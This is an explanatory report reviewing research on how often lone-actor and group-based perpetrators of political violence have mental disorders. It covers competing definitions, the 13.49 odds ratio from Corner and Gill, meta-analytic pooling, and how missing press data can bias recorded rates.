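# Psychological profiles of lone-actor and group-based political violence

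## What counts as acting alone, and what is being compared?

People who commit political violence alone have a history of mental disorder more often than people who commit it as members of a group. *Make out that the fellow is insane* (Silke, 2024) gives the much-cited figures of 31.9% for lone attackers and 3.4% for group members. Most lone attackers in those figures have no such history, and almost nobody with a mental disorder ever attacks anyone. The finding also interests people who study power, because anyone who wanted to seize power has normally needed followers, and lone attackers are a rare case of people who can act without them. If lone attackers differ from group members, the difference may show who acts when they don't need anyone else's help, which is why the finding now comes up in arguments about AI.

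Most of this research uses the word "terrorism". The criminologist Paul Gill, whose team began building a database of lone attackers in 2011, explains in *The Data Collection Challenge* (2020) that they used the official British definition, which covers the use or threat of action to influence a government, intimidate the public or advance a political, religious or ideological cause. The action can be serious damage to property as well as violence against people. This report uses "political violence" in roughly the same sense.

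### Four kinds of attacker

A lone actor plans and carries out political violence without belonging to a group or taking direction from one. The standard example is Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people and injured twenty-three over seventeen years. *A dimensional approach to analyzing lone offender terrorism* (Borum, Fein and Vossekuil, 2012) reports that he chose his own targets, built and delivered his own bombs, and had no known exchanges with other militants.

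A solo actor also attacks alone, but a group has trained, equipped or directed him. On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up a Detroit-bound airliner with explosives hidden in his underwear. He had trained in an al-Qaeda camp, other people had built the bomb, and after his arrest he reportedly said that al-Qaeda had directed him. Borum and colleagues don't consider him any more of a "lone offender" than a typical suicide bomber.

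A lone dyad is two people who plan and carry out an attack together, independently of any group. The married couple who shot dead fourteen people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015 fit this description because the Islamic State had inspired them but not sent them.

A group actor acts as a member of an organised group or cell. The nine men who attacked Paris in November 2015 are a clear case because the Islamic State had recruited them in person and assigned them the attack. In a 2017 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Gill and the psychologist Emily Corner set the minimum size of a group at three people and list both the Paris and San Bernardino attacks.

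### Where the definitions part

Few researchers would disagree about how to classify Kaczynski or the Paris attackers. Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people with a truck bomb in Oklahoma City in 1995, is harder to classify. He belonged to no terrorist organisation and took no orders, but his friend Terry Nichols helped him rent storage space, acquire the explosives and build the bomb.

Whether McVeigh acted alone depends on the definition used. The table below gives four: those of COT, a Dutch crisis-management institute; PET, the Danish security service; the FBI's Behavioral Analysis Unit; and Christopher Hewitt, who wrote a history of terrorism in America. Borum and colleagues give the wording of all four, and Gill adds that Hewitt allowed for several accomplices. The last column is a plain reading of each definition.

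| Definition | How many people | Ties to others | McVeigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| COT, "lone operator" | One | No group or network, no leader's direct influence, no outside command | Out |
| PET, "lone wolf" | One | No contact, even in the past, with a terrorist group or any radicalised person | Out |
| FBI unit, "lone offender" | One or a few | No direction or influence from an organised group | In |
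| Hewitt, "freelancer" | Several allowed | Not a member of a terrorist group, nor under orders from an extremist organisation | In |

Schuurman, Lindekilde and colleagues (2017), in *End of the Lone Wolf*, argue for a narrow category that excludes pairs and small cells, because peer pressure and leader–follower relations begin as soon as two people start planning together. Yet they also cite McVeigh as a lone actor who had help. In just under a third of their 125 cases from Western Europe and North America, someone else had given concrete assistance with the attack, from bomb-making advice to a safe house afterwards. Even if researchers exclude pairs, they still have to decide how much help a lone actor can receive.

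The vocabulary is also confusing. PET uses "solo terrorism" both for people who attack under instruction and for people who once had contact with extremists but attack on their own initiative. Borum and colleagues use "solo" to mean nearly the opposite, an attacker who had no direct assistance. American white supremacists popularised the label "lone wolf" in the 1990s. Many academics have stopped using it, partly because it is flattering to people who are often incompetent.

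Practical needs shape definitions too. Gill acknowledges that his team counted lone dyads and solo actors along with lone actors because they had promised a statistical analysis and needed a bigger sample than a strict definition would yield. They stopped at pairs because they doubted they could find enough information about plots with more people. They also required only that a person be alone at the time of the attack, not throughout the process of becoming an extremist, because it is far easier to establish whether someone was alone during the attack. However, they coded each type separately, and Gill later dropped the dyads and solo actors.

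The definition of a lone actor affects the measured gap in mental disorder between lone actors and group members. Corner and Gill report in their Combating Terrorism Center article that recorded disorder is less common among solo actors and dyads than among lone actors proper, so a study that combines all three will tend to show a smaller gap with groups. Other definitions could distort the comparison much more. Gill notes that at least one published definition excludes anyone with a history of mental illness, so a study using it would find no lone actors with such a history, whatever the true rate.

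Whether a case is included also depends on motive. In July 2024 a teenager, Axel Rudakubana, murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, England, and no clear political motive ever emerged. *Lone-Actor terrorism in Europe*, published by CIDOB, a Barcelona institute for international affairs, uses the case to discuss whether such an attack is terrorism or some other kind of extreme violence. A database that includes many attackers like him will contain people whose violence had little to do with politics. Groups rarely present this problem, because they usually announce what they are fighting for.

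Borum and colleagues would rather place each attacker on three scales than in a category. The scales measure how much help he had ("loneness"), how far others steered his decisions ("direction"), and how political his reasons were ("motivation"). Schuurman and colleagues likewise describe a continuum from truly lone to group-based, and regard Kaczynski as an exception. *Scattered Attacks*, a study of how lone attacks cluster in time and place, starts from a recurrent finding that most lone actors are "not that alone", since many have personal ties to radical networks. A continuum seems to describe these cases well, but comparing averages still requires a dividing line between lone and group actors, and the studies that draw one are splitting a scale on which many people fall near the middle.

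### What the studies measure

Strictly, a mental disorder is a condition that a clinician has diagnosed. Sarma, Carthy and Cox (2022) use this definition in *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour*, a review of 73 samples of terrorists, because nobody can reliably infer a diagnosis from symptoms described in press coverage of a trial. A disorder is suspected when someone has noticed signs but no diagnosis is on record. "Psychological problem" is a broader term that can include ordinary distress, such as low mood that follows a bereavement and lifts without treatment.

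The case of Omar Mateen, who killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016, shows how the standard of evidence affects who is counted as mentally ill. His former wife told reporters that he was mentally ill. Corner and Gill, in the Combating Terrorism Center article, found no evidence of any mental health intervention and left him out of their count, but a researcher who accepted a relative's word would have included him. *The relationship between mental health problems and terrorism*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, points out that disorders are hard to observe from outside. Some studies therefore deliberately use a looser test, and may record "psychological distress" instead, on evidence such as self-harm or a suicide attempt.

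Lifetime prevalence is the share of a sample that has had a condition at any point in life, while current prevalence is the share that has it now. A man treated for depression at nineteen who attacks at forty counts toward lifetime prevalence but perhaps not current prevalence. Sarma and colleagues estimate the lifetime prevalence of diagnosed disorder in the general population at 29%, so a history of disorder is common. A lifetime figure for attackers also doesn't show whether the disorder came before or after the violence.

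Odds ratios cause more trouble. The odds of a trait are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not. An odds ratio divides the odds in one sample by the odds in another, and a result of 1 means no difference. Take the figures at the head of this section:

- lone attackers: 31.9 ÷ 68.1 ≈ 0.47
- group members: 3.4 ÷ 96.6 ≈ 0.035
- odds ratio: 0.47 ÷ 0.035 ≈ 13

*A False Dichotomy* (Corner and Gill, 2015), the source of these figures, correctly gives 13.49 as an odds ratio. In a later article for the Combating Terrorism Center, Corner and Gill mistakenly wrote that lone actors were 13.5 times more likely to have a disorder. The share of people with a disorder is about nine times as high among lone attackers as among group members, which is still a very large difference.

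Researchers take open-source data from news reports, court papers and other public material, which coders search for each trait on a list. Closed-source data come from restricted police, prison, intelligence or health files. Gill's team began with a commercial news archive and later worked with the Greater Manchester Police on closed files.

### From the terrorist personality to the lone actor

The belief that terrorists must be mad is old. Silke traces it to the historian Josephus, who attributed the violence of Jewish rebels against Rome to "the madness of desperate men". Silke also cites Napoleon, who ordered in 1809 that a German student who had tried to assassinate him be described as insane if anyone talked about the attempt.

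In the 1970s, academics took up the belief. Borum's *Psychology of Terrorism* describes an early literature that relied mostly on psychoanalysis and explained terrorists by their narcissism or their hostility toward their parents. Other writers explained them mainly by psychopathy. Corner, Taylor and colleagues, in *Reviewing the links between violent extremism and personality, personality disorders, and psychopathy*, call this speculation, based mainly on popular culture and a wish to attribute disorders to people who commit such acts.

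According to Sarma and colleagues, repeated studies of members of organisations then failed to support the link the theory predicted, and many in the field concluded that people in groups like the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and ETA in the Basque Country had no more mental health difficulties than anyone else. The political scientist Martha Crenshaw had written in *The Causes of Terrorism* (1981) that "the outstanding common characteristic of terrorists is their normality".

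That sentence has been repeated more widely than the evidence behind it. Crenshaw introduced it by saying how limited the data were. Her support included a psychiatrist's examination of four members of the Red Army Faction, a West German left-wing group, which found no psychosis or neurosis. She also cited a historian's remark that Narodnaya Volya, the Russian revolutionary organisation that assassinated the tsar in 1881, had brought together very different characters. More evidence was available by 1998, when Silke reviewed the field in *Cheshire-cat logic*. He judged the findings in favour of pathology rare and generally poor, and the evidence of normality more plentiful and better. He also complained that writers who could not find disorders had fallen back on claiming that terrorists had the *traits* of disordered personalities without the disorders, which was hard to test.

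Silke's criticism of the pathology theory holds up well, but the best-known evidence that terrorists are psychologically normal came from members of organisations. Some scholars excluded lone actors by definition. Bruce Hoffman, a leading historian of terrorism, wrote in the 1990s that violence had to come from an organisation with some chain of command to count as terrorism. The finding that IRA members were psychologically ordinary is not evidence about people who never joined a group.

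Later writers overstated the consensus anyway. In *There and back again*, Gill and Corner (2017) found that writers who cited the influential reviews of the period consistently misinterpreted them. Their earlier work, quoted in *The Transformation of Mohamed Atta*, an article on one of the September 11 hijackers, describes how the field jumped from the position that all terrorists are mentally ill to the position that a terrorist by definition cannot be.

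Researchers returned to the question of mental disorder once they began to count lone attackers separately. Hewitt had reported a higher rate of disorder among lone attackers in 2003, and ten years later Jeff Gruenewald, Steven Chermak and Joshua Freilich found the same pattern among far-right killers in the United States. Gill's team had started work a month after Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway. They found more mental health problems in their cases than they had expected, and Corner joined them to record each diagnosis, its date and the symptoms. Her comparison of lone actors with group members followed in 2015. Sarma and colleagues, however, found no sign that terrorist samples taken together have more mental health difficulties than the public, though they allowed that the rate may be higher among lone actors.

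By then the contrast between lone and group attackers went beyond diagnoses, and it now consists of three claims. One is that lone actors more often have a mental disorder. Another is that they are more fixated on grievances. A grievance is a felt injustice, personal or political, that the person blames on someone. A fixation is a preoccupation with a person or cause so intense that it damages the rest of someone's life. *The role of grievance in fatal family violence* traces interest in grievance to research on people who threatened, stalked and attacked public figures, often in pursuit of a highly personal cause.

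The remaining claim is that lone actors hold more idiosyncratic ideologies, meaning justifications for violence that they have assembled themselves rather than taken whole from a movement. The forensic psychiatrist Marc Sageman, whom Borum and colleagues cite, applied this claim to only some lone actors. He distinguished "real lone wolves", who typically belong to an online community of like-minded people, from solitary mass murderers, whose beliefs are more peculiar to themselves. The three claims often appear together, but any one of them could be true without the others. For example, a person can be consumed by a grievance without having a disorder, and someone with a long psychiatric history can hold a movement's doctrine exactly as the movement teaches it.

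## How much more often do lone attackers have a mental disorder than group members?

Researchers have compared lone attackers with group members at least half a dozen times since 2003. Most of these comparisons found more mental disorder among the lone attackers, but the size of the gap varies widely. Hewitt's 2003 book, the first comparison listed in Corner's lecture slides *Terrorism and Psychopathology*, looked at terrorists of many ideologies in the United States and found a disorder in 22% of the lone attackers and 8.1% of the others.

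Later researchers mostly found a wider gap. One possible reason is that Hewitt's definition of a "freelancer" allowed several accomplices. If he used it for this count, some of his lone attackers belonged to small cells, and small cells may resemble larger groups.

### Far-right killers in the United States

A comparison across many ideologies can mislead if some causes attract both more lone attackers and more people with a disorder. Gruenewald, Chermak and Freilich (2013), in *Distinguishing "Loner" Attacks from Other Domestic Extremist Violence*, avoided most of this problem by studying only far-right attacks in the United States. They took 139 fatal attacks between 1990 and 2010 from the Extremist Crime Database and compared 47 lone attackers with 92 other killers. They found a reported history of mental illness in 19 of the lone attackers (40.4%) and 7 of the others (7.6%).

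According to START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, more than half of each sample had an adult criminal record, and there was no significant difference in reported drug or alcohol abuse. This is mild evidence against the suspicion that lone attackers only appear to have more mental illness because journalists investigated their lives more thoroughly, which should also have turned up more drinking and drug use.

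The same three criminologists divided the cases more finely in a companion paper, *Far-Right Lone Wolf Homicides in the United States* (2013). "Loners" did not associate with other extremists, "lone wolves" had ties to hate groups but killed alone, and "wolf packs" were small cells with ties to hate groups. The University of Arkansas' *Fewer Incidents of Far-Right, Lone-Wolf Homicide Since Sept. 11, Study Shows* reports psychological disorders in 40% of loners, 20% of lone wolves and 3% of wolf pack members.

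Loners and lone wolves both killed alone, but the rate of mental disorder was twice as high among loners. Whether someone attacks alone therefore can't be the whole explanation, and ties to other extremists also seem to matter. The companion paper uses the same database, so it refines the first result but doesn't independently confirm it.

### Where the odds ratio of 13.49 comes from

*A False Dichotomy* followed in 2015, with 119 lone attackers and a matched sample of 119 group members. The news site HuffPost reported that the lone attackers had offended in the United States and Europe since 1990, and that Corner and Gill built their profiles from news stories, scholarly articles and public records. The percentages, 31.9% and 3.4%, fit only one pair of whole numbers:

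| | Disorder | No disorder | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone attackers | 38 | 81 | 38 ÷ 81 = 0.469 |
| Group members | 4 | 115 | 4 ÷ 115 = 0.0348 |

Dividing 0.469 by 0.0348 gives 13.49, so the counts reproduce the published figure exactly.

The odds ratio looks much larger than the 29-point difference in percentages for two reasons. First, only 4 group members had a disorder, and dividing the 38 lone attackers who had one by such a small number gives 9.5. Second, fewer lone attackers (81) than group members (115) had no disorder, which raises the result by a further factor of 115 ÷ 81, or 1.42. Multiplying 9.5 by 1.42 gives the odds ratio of 13.49.

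Corner and Gill's odds ratio depends on only four group members with a disorder, so small coding errors could change it substantially. If the coders had missed four more group members with a disorder, the ratio would fall to 6.5. If two of the four did not have one, it would rise to 27. If the samples are treated as independent, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4.6 to 39. The far-right counts of 19 and 7 give an odds ratio of 8.2, with an interval of about 3 to 22. These intervals overlap too much to conclude that Corner and Gill found the stronger effect. Measured in percentage points, the far-right gap is the larger of the two, at 33 points.

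Some of the 38 had no recorded diagnosis. Corner and Gill told Sarma and colleagues that they coded some cases by matching reported symptoms to the International Classification of Diseases, the World Health Organization's diagnostic manual. The figure therefore includes both diagnosed and suspected disorders. Sarma and colleagues also classify the far-right figures as suspected disorder.

Corner and Gill also compared lone attackers with and without a disorder. They found little support for the assumption, referred to in their paper's title, that an attacker must be either a terrorist or mentally ill. Attackers with a disorder were at least as likely as the others to stockpile weapons, train, choose their targets carefully and claim responsibility, and they were more likely to kill or injure someone. This evidence counts against some writers' argument that people with psychological disorders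 lack the discipline for terrorism, at least for attacks that one person can carry out.

The attackers with a disorder had more stress, both recent and long-standing. They were more likely to have suffered prejudice recently and to be facing an imminent change in their circumstances. They were also "18.07 times more likely" to have a spouse or partner in a wider movement, though this figure is presumably another odds ratio. When Corner and Gill looked at particular diagnoses, they found that only schizophrenia and related disorders were associated with a history of violence, while autism was associated with obsessive tendencies and more activity online. Some of these associations probably arose by chance, because there were only 38 people to divide among the diagnoses and many traits to test.

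### From lone actors to groups by degrees

*Mental Health Disorders and the Terrorist* (Corner, Gill and Mason, 2016) compares four categories of attacker instead of only lone and group. It puts the rate of mental disorder at 40% among lone actors, about 20% among solo actors, just over 5% among members of lone dyads and under 3% among group members. The group sample consisted of 544 people linked to 85 designated terrorist organisations.

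Their solo actors had about the same rate of mental disorder as the far-right "lone wolves" in the American study. The categories are not identical, since a lone wolf in that study might have belonged to a hate group without receiving any help or orders from it. Still, two teams using different databases found that people who attacked alone but had ties to a group had a rate about halfway between the highest and lowest rates.

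In the same paper's sample of 153 attackers, schizophrenia was the most common diagnosis, at 8.5%, or 13 people. The rate in the general population is about 1%, so a random sample of that size would contain one or two, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Corner and colleagues also found higher rates of autism spectrum disorder (3.3%) and delusional disorder (2.0%) than in the general population, but these figures represent only five and three people. In a psychiatric review, *Radicalisation in adolescents*, Kasinathan and Parsons (2024) cite similar rates for the three conditions and add that all of them were more common among lone actors than among group actors.

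Other conditions, including depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder and sleep disorders, were *less* common than in the general population. Depression affected 7.2% of the sample. This rate may be low partly because an old episode of depression is less likely to appear in public records than a psychotic illness. Lone attackers had higher rates of only a few conditions, and only the schizophrenia finding is based on more than a handful of people.

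The 153 were most likely all lone actors, although Corner and Gill later described them as a mixture of lone actors, solo actors and dyads. They also said that over 40% of the 153 had a diagnosis. If the rate was 40% among lone actors and much lower among the other two types, the rate for a mixture of all three would be below 40%.

### Risk assessments from England and Wales

The evidence so far comes largely from public sources. *An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales* (Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, 2024) used specialist risk-assessment reports on people convicted of extremist offences. Its sample was 143 attackers sentenced between 1983 and 2021: 44 lone actors, 20 people in lone dyads and 79 group actors. Both the lone actors and the dyads were significantly more likely than the group actors to have mental health issues.

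Nottingham Trent University's *Differences between lone, pair and group terror attackers analysed in study* reports mental illness, personality disorder or neurodivergence in 57% of the lone actors (25 people), 45% of those who acted in pairs (9) and 10% of the group actors (8). Neurodivergence includes conditions such as autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A person with ADHD and no mental illness would count towards the 57%, so that figure is not closely comparable with the 31.9% in Corner and Gill's study.

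The ratios in the table come from the head counts in the 2013, 2015 and 2024 rows, and from the percentages in the other two.

| Comparison | Lone | Group | Gap in points | Lone share ÷ group share | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt, 2003 | 22% | 8.1% | 14 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Gruenewald and colleagues, 2013 | 40.4% | 7.6% | 33 | 5.3 | 8.2 |
| *A False Dichotomy*, 2015 | 31.9% | 3.4% | 29 | 9.5 | 13.49 |
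| Corner and colleagues, 2016 | 40% | under 3% | over 37 | over 13 | over 21 |
| Kenyon and colleagues, 2024 | 57% | 10% | 47 | 5.6 | 11.7 |

The five rows are not independent. Corner and Gill worked on two of the studies, and at least three include American attackers, so the same people may have been counted more than once. The studies also rank differently depending on the measure. Kenyon and colleagues found the widest gap in percentage points, but they also recorded a higher rate of disorder among group members, so their odds ratio is lower than Corner and Gill's.

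The English and Welsh figures for dyads are hard to reconcile with the earlier gradient. In the 2016 study, just over 5% of people who attacked in pairs had a mental disorder, which is close to the rate for group members. The English and Welsh rate was 45%, much closer to that of lone actors. The wide definition may account for some of the difference, and 20 people is a small sample. Without studies of more pairs, it is unclear whether the rate drops as soon as a second person joins or only in larger groups.

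The 57% figure is also an exception to the general finding that most lone attackers have no recorded disorder. It is almost no use for judging how dangerous someone with one of these conditions is, because the 25 lone actors it is based on were sentenced over nearly four decades in a country where well over ten million people have had a mental disorder at some time. The professionals who assessed the attackers also did not rate the lone actors as a higher risk than the group actors.

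### Could time or ideology explain the gap?

Kenyon and colleagues found that lone attacks had become more prominent over the years and group attacks less so. Clinicians also diagnose autism and ADHD far more readily now than they did in the 1980s, so a lone attacker sentenced in 2019 might have a diagnosis that an otherwise identical bomber sentenced in 1989 never received. Some of the gap between lone attackers and group members would then reflect when they were assessed.

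Changes in recording over time could hardly explain the whole gap. If lone and group attackers had the same rate of these conditions, and recent assessors only recorded more of them than early ones, recent assessors would have to record a condition in at least 57% of all attackers, including group members, and early assessors in no more than 10%. It would also require that at most about one group case in six be recent. Such a drastic change in recording is hard to believe, though a smaller one could have widened an existing gap.

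Older data show the same pattern. Hewitt published his figures in 2003, before the recent growth in such diagnoses, and the far-right killings all took place by 2010. Time may have partly affected the far-right result too, since the lone killers were more likely than the others to have struck on or after September 11, 2001. But the gap in that result was 33 percentage points within two decades.

Ideology is a more serious rival explanation. In England and Wales, extreme right-wing attackers more often acted alone or in pairs, while Islamists more often acted in groups. Rates of mental disorder also differ by ideology among lone attackers. Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 lone attackers and found a diagnosed disorder in 25% of those inspired by al-Qaeda and 52% of those focused on a single issue, such as abortion or animal rights. A sample with many single-issue lone attackers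 and many jihadist group members would therefore show a gap even if acting alone made no difference.

The best check on both explanations is to compare attackers who shared an ideology and acted within a short period. Corner and Gill made a preliminary comparison of this kind, using media reports of 76 people who carried out attacks in the West, possibly under the influence of the Islamic State, between May 2014 and September 2016. They found a history of psychiatric or psychological treatment, or a diagnosis after the attack, for 21 of the 76. None of the 21 was among the 15 attackers the Islamic State had recruited in person and sent. If the rate had been the same for everyone, about four of those 15 would have had such a history or diagnosis.

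Time and ideology can explain little of that difference, but the evidence is thin. Nearly all of the 15 belonged to the teams that attacked Paris and Brussels, so the comparison rests almost entirely on two plots. Some of the attackers whom the Islamic State had only inspired acted in twos and threes, not alone. The count of zero is based on press reports, which may have missed disorders.

### Clinical interviews and health registers

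Researchers who examine attackers in person don't have to rely on news reports. For *Interviews With, and Tests of, Palestinian Independent Assailants*, Ariel Merari and Boaz Ganor interviewed 45 imprisoned Palestinians who had attacked Israeli targets on their own initiative. A clinical psychologist interviewed and tested 39 of them. Of those 39, 26 (two-thirds) had a psychotic background, a severe personality disorder, suicidality or some combination of these. That rate is higher than any of those from public sources.

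Merari and Ganor identified three dominant motives: a wish to die, a psychotic state, and nationalist and religious conviction. The motive also shaped how the person carried out the attack. These findings suggest that the disorder was the main reason for the violence for some of these attackers but not others, which a count of diagnoses would not show.

The two-thirds figure has limits because suicidality is not itself a mental disorder, some of the distress may have developed in prison, and the study had no group members to compare with these 39. The closest comparison comes from earlier research in which Merari's team tested would-be suicide bombers and Palestinians involved in other kinds of terrorism. They diagnosed an avoidant or dependent personality disorder in 60% of the would-be bombers and 17% of the others, and found depressive symptoms in 53% and 8%. These bombers were not lone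 actors, since organisers had arranged such missions. Rates of disorder can evidently be high among people whom a group sends to attack, and a single average for "group members" hides that.

Sweden's population registers record hospital care for everyone, whether or not the press has covered them. *Lone threats* (Rostami, Mondani and colleagues, 2024) used these registers, with health data going back to 1980, to compare 30 male lone actors with their brothers and with other male violent extremists. The lone actors had considerably more mental disorder than either group.

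The lone actors' brothers share much of their family background, so comparing the two makes it less likely that a difficult home or a poor neighbourhood explains the result. The registers also show that the lone actors had often committed ordinary crimes with other people, so they were not loners in every part of their lives.

The Swedish study included only 30 men, so it is better evidence that a gap exists than of how large the gap is. The comparison group may also be unusual. In *Perspectives on Violent Extremism* (2025), Rostami and several of the same co-authors found that severe mental disorder was less common among Swedish extremists than in international data. The gap between lone actors and group members may therefore be larger in Sweden than elsewhere.

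### Researchers who found little or no gap

Unlike some other studies, *Distinguishing lone from group actor terrorists* (Dhumad, Candilis and colleagues, 2022) did not find a difference in mental disorder between lone and group actors. It studied 160 men convicted of terrorism in Iraq and concluded that the two types were "almost indistinguishable". The lone actors were less likely to be unemployed and less likely to believe that terrorism had achieved its goals. In the final analysis, the only trait that distinguished the two was having an authoritarian father, which group actors were three times more likely to report.

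The Iraqi study used primary data from the men themselves, so press coverage can't explain its result. Iraq also differs greatly from the United States and Sweden. Years of insurgency had made armed groups a familiar part of life there, and acting alone may not have set a man apart in the same way. The result is a good reason not to assume that a gap found in Western countries exists everywhere.

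Some of the Western evidence for a gap also comes from small samples. *Who Commits Terrorism Alone?* (Schuurman and Carthy, 2023) lists several studies that found more diagnosed mental illness among lone actors, but one of these, by Knight and colleagues in 2022, had only nine lone actors and 15 group members.

The evidence that most complicates the comparison is about group members. *Psychopathology of Young Terrorist Offenders, and the Interaction With Ideology and Grievances* (Duits, Alberda and Kempes, 2022) used judicial files on 166 jihadist offenders in five European countries, about 70% of whom had acted with others. Psychiatrists or psychologists had written forensic reports on 106 of the 166. Among the offenders who had acted with others and had a report, 77% of those aged 21 or under and 69% of those over 21 had symptoms or traits of a disorder.

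Kasinathan and Parsons cite this study as finding no significant difference between lone and group offenders, but the non-significant difference that Duits and colleagues report alongside those percentages is between younger and older offenders. The rates for everyone with a report, including lone offenders, were 81% and 73%. These are slightly higher than the rates for people who acted with others, so the lone offenders' rates must have been somewhat higher still. The gap is much smaller than the one in Corner and Gill's figures.

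Symptoms and traits are a looser standard than a disorder, and courts may order reports mainly on defendants who seem unwell. The forensic reports recorded a disorder in 49 people. Even if none of the 60 offenders without a report had one, that is 30% of the whole sample. This is about the same as the 29% lifetime prevalence in the general population that Sarma and colleagues use as a benchmark, based on published global figures. A rate of 30% is very hard to reconcile with a rate of 3% among group members.

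At the benchmark rate of 29%, 119 random members of the public would include about 35 people with a history of mental disorder. In *A False Dichotomy*, Corner and Gill found 38 among the lone attackers and 4 among the group members. So although lone attackers have more schizophrenia than the public, their overall rate of disorder is close to the public's, while the group members' rate is far lower. Either militant groups have far less mental disorder than the societies around them, or researchers who rely on public sources have missed most of the disorder among group members.

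## How much of the difference comes from the way the data are collected?

Using public sources, Corner and Gill found a rate of mental disorder of about 3% among group members, a small fraction of the rate in the general public. Pooling many studies gives a much higher figure. Sarma and colleagues gathered 56 papers on 73 samples of terrorists, totaling 13,648 people. Many samples overlapped, so they compared lone actors with other terrorists using 37 samples containing 5,082 people.

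One meta-analysis counted any "mental health difficulty", which covers diagnosed disorders, suspected disorders and psychological problems. Where a study reported more than one of these, the meta-analysis used the loosest. The pooled rate was 36.1% in the 14 samples of lone actors and 20.5% in the 23 other samples. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about twice in a thousand.

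| Lifetime measure | Samples | Pooled rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed disorder | 18 | 17.4% | 11.1–26.3% |
| Suspected disorder | 8 | 23.2% | 13.8–36.4% |
| Psychological problems | 21 | 28.5% | 21.0–37.5% |
| Any difficulty, all samples | 37 | 25.5% | 20.2–31.6% |
| Any difficulty, lone actors | 14 | 36.1% | 29.1–43.7% |
| Any difficulty, all other samples | 23 | 20.5% | 15.0–27.5% |

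The gap is smaller when the data are pooled, but it remains. The pooled rates of 36.1% and 20.5% give an odds ratio of about 2.2, compared with 3.2 from Hewitt's figures, the smallest of the direct comparisons, and 13.49 from Corner and Gill's.

Loose categories explain some of the shrinkage in the difference. Liem and colleagues' lone-actor sample of European cases includes cells of up to three people, and some of the other samples mix lone actors with group members. Both practices make lone actors and group members look more alike. The samples also differ greatly from one another. Among the 23 that did not focus specifically on lone actors, about 94% of the variation in rates reflected real differences between samples rather than chance, so a particular militant group could have a rate far from 20.5%.

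*A False Dichotomy*, by Corner and Gill, reports suspected disorder in 3.4% of 119 group members, a far lower rate than in most of the other samples. When Sarma and colleagues removed this study from the eight samples that measured suspected disorder, the pooled rate rose from 23.2% to 29.5%.

### Are group members healthier than the public?

Sarma and colleagues use a general-population benchmark of 29.2% (confidence interval 25.9% to 32.6%), taken from Steel and colleagues' pooled analysis of surveys covering more than 450,000 people aged 16 to 65. The rate for lone actors is somewhat higher, though its confidence interval just reaches 29.2%, and the rate for other terrorists is lower. Almost two-thirds of the lone actors had no recorded difficulty of any kind.

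The benchmark counts only disorders, while the terrorist rates also include milder problems. A benchmark that included milder problems would be higher, perhaps much higher. In a British study that followed people born in 1958, about half reported psychological distress at some point. Compared with that figure, lone actors look no worse than the public, and group members look healthier than both.

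But in the surveys behind the benchmark, every participant answered a structured set of diagnostic questions, so the results include disorders that no doctor had noticed. Most of the terrorist samples include only what someone had already recorded. A man who had panic attacks for a year and told nobody would count in the survey but be missing from the database. This error has the opposite effect, making disorders look rarer among terrorists, and it could be large enough to explain the whole shortfall among group members.

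The benchmark also depends on the country. *Tracking the mental health of a nation*, a survey of Singapore in 2016, puts lifetime prevalence at 13.8%, and *The epidemiology of mental and substance use disorders in Australia 2020–22* puts it at 40.2%. The rate among lone actors is well over twice Singapore's and slightly below Australia's. Most of the terrorist samples come from Western countries, so the Australian figure may be the better guide. Prevalence can also change over time. *Are common mental disorders more persistent over time?* reports that the share of people in the Netherlands with an anxiety disorder in a given year rose from 10.1% in 2007–2009 to 15.6% in 2019–2022.

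About 90% of the people in the average terrorist sample were men, but this has little effect on comparisons of overall rates of mental disorder, because Australian men and women had the same rate. However, a quarter of the men had had a substance use disorder, twice the share among women. Some terrorism researchers, including Gruenewald and colleagues, record drug and alcohol abuse separately from mental illness, so their mental illness figures omit a type of disorder that makes up much of the benchmark for men.

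There is also direct evidence that some group members are less mentally healthy than the public. CREST reports above-average rates of severe disorders among jihadists and foreign fighters, and disproportionately high rates of mental health problems in white supremacist movements. Thijssen and colleagues studied 82 people in a Dutch prison's terrorism wings and found an ordinary overall rate of disorder but more schizophrenia and autism than they expected. Group members may well have less disorder than the public on average, but we can't establish that from these data.

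### When silence counts as health

When a newspaper profile doesn't mention a psychiatric history, the person may have had none, or the reporter may never have asked. Researchers have to decide how to code the omission, and their choice can completely change a result.

LaFree and colleagues studied 1,473 extremists in the United States using public sources, and found information about mental health for only 284. About 123 people had a mental illness, which is 43% of those 284 and 8.4% of the full sample. The lower figure is correct only if all 1,189 people about whom nothing was known were well, so Silke is wrong to cite it as evidence that terrorists have considerably less mental illness than the average American. The 43% is no better as an estimate, because reporters are more likely to mention mental health when someone is ill. From these data alone, the true rate could be anything from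 8.4% to 89%.

Sarma and colleagues calculated every rate as a share of the full sample for consistency. This was reasonable, but it counts every unknown as a "no", so their pooled rates from public sources are closer to minimums than to best estimates.

This rule can even reverse a finding. Liem and colleagues found some indication of mental illness in 36 of 98 European lone actors and 47 of 300 ordinary homicide offenders, which gives the lone actors about three times the odds (odds ratio 3.13). But there was no information for 202 of the homicide offenders. Excluding them leaves 47 of 98 with an indication of illness, and the lone actors then have lower odds (odds ratio 0.63).

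The standard of evidence matters about as much. Anton Weenink used Dutch police files on people who had travelled to Syria to fight, or who seemed likely to. In his first study, 6% of 140 people had a clinical diagnosis. His second study no longer required a diagnosis, and it found psychological problems in 28% of 319 people. Weenink attributed the increase to the change in coding. Gill likewise shows that decisions about what to collect and how to code it affected how common some traits appeared in his own team's database.

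Missing information lowers the recorded rates for both lone actors and group members. It creates a false gap between them only if researchers miss more information about group members, and there are reasons to think they do.

### Newspapers and defence lawyers

Reporters covering a lone attacker have only one life to explain, so they interview the neighbours, the former wife and the old schoolteacher, and someone usually remembers odd behaviour. When nine men attack together in an organisation's name, reporters can take the motive from the organisation, and few newspapers print nine full biographies. Liem and colleagues report no missing information on mental illness for any of their 98 lone actors, which is consistent with this detailed coverage, though their coders may simply have entered "no" when the sources didn't mention mental illness.

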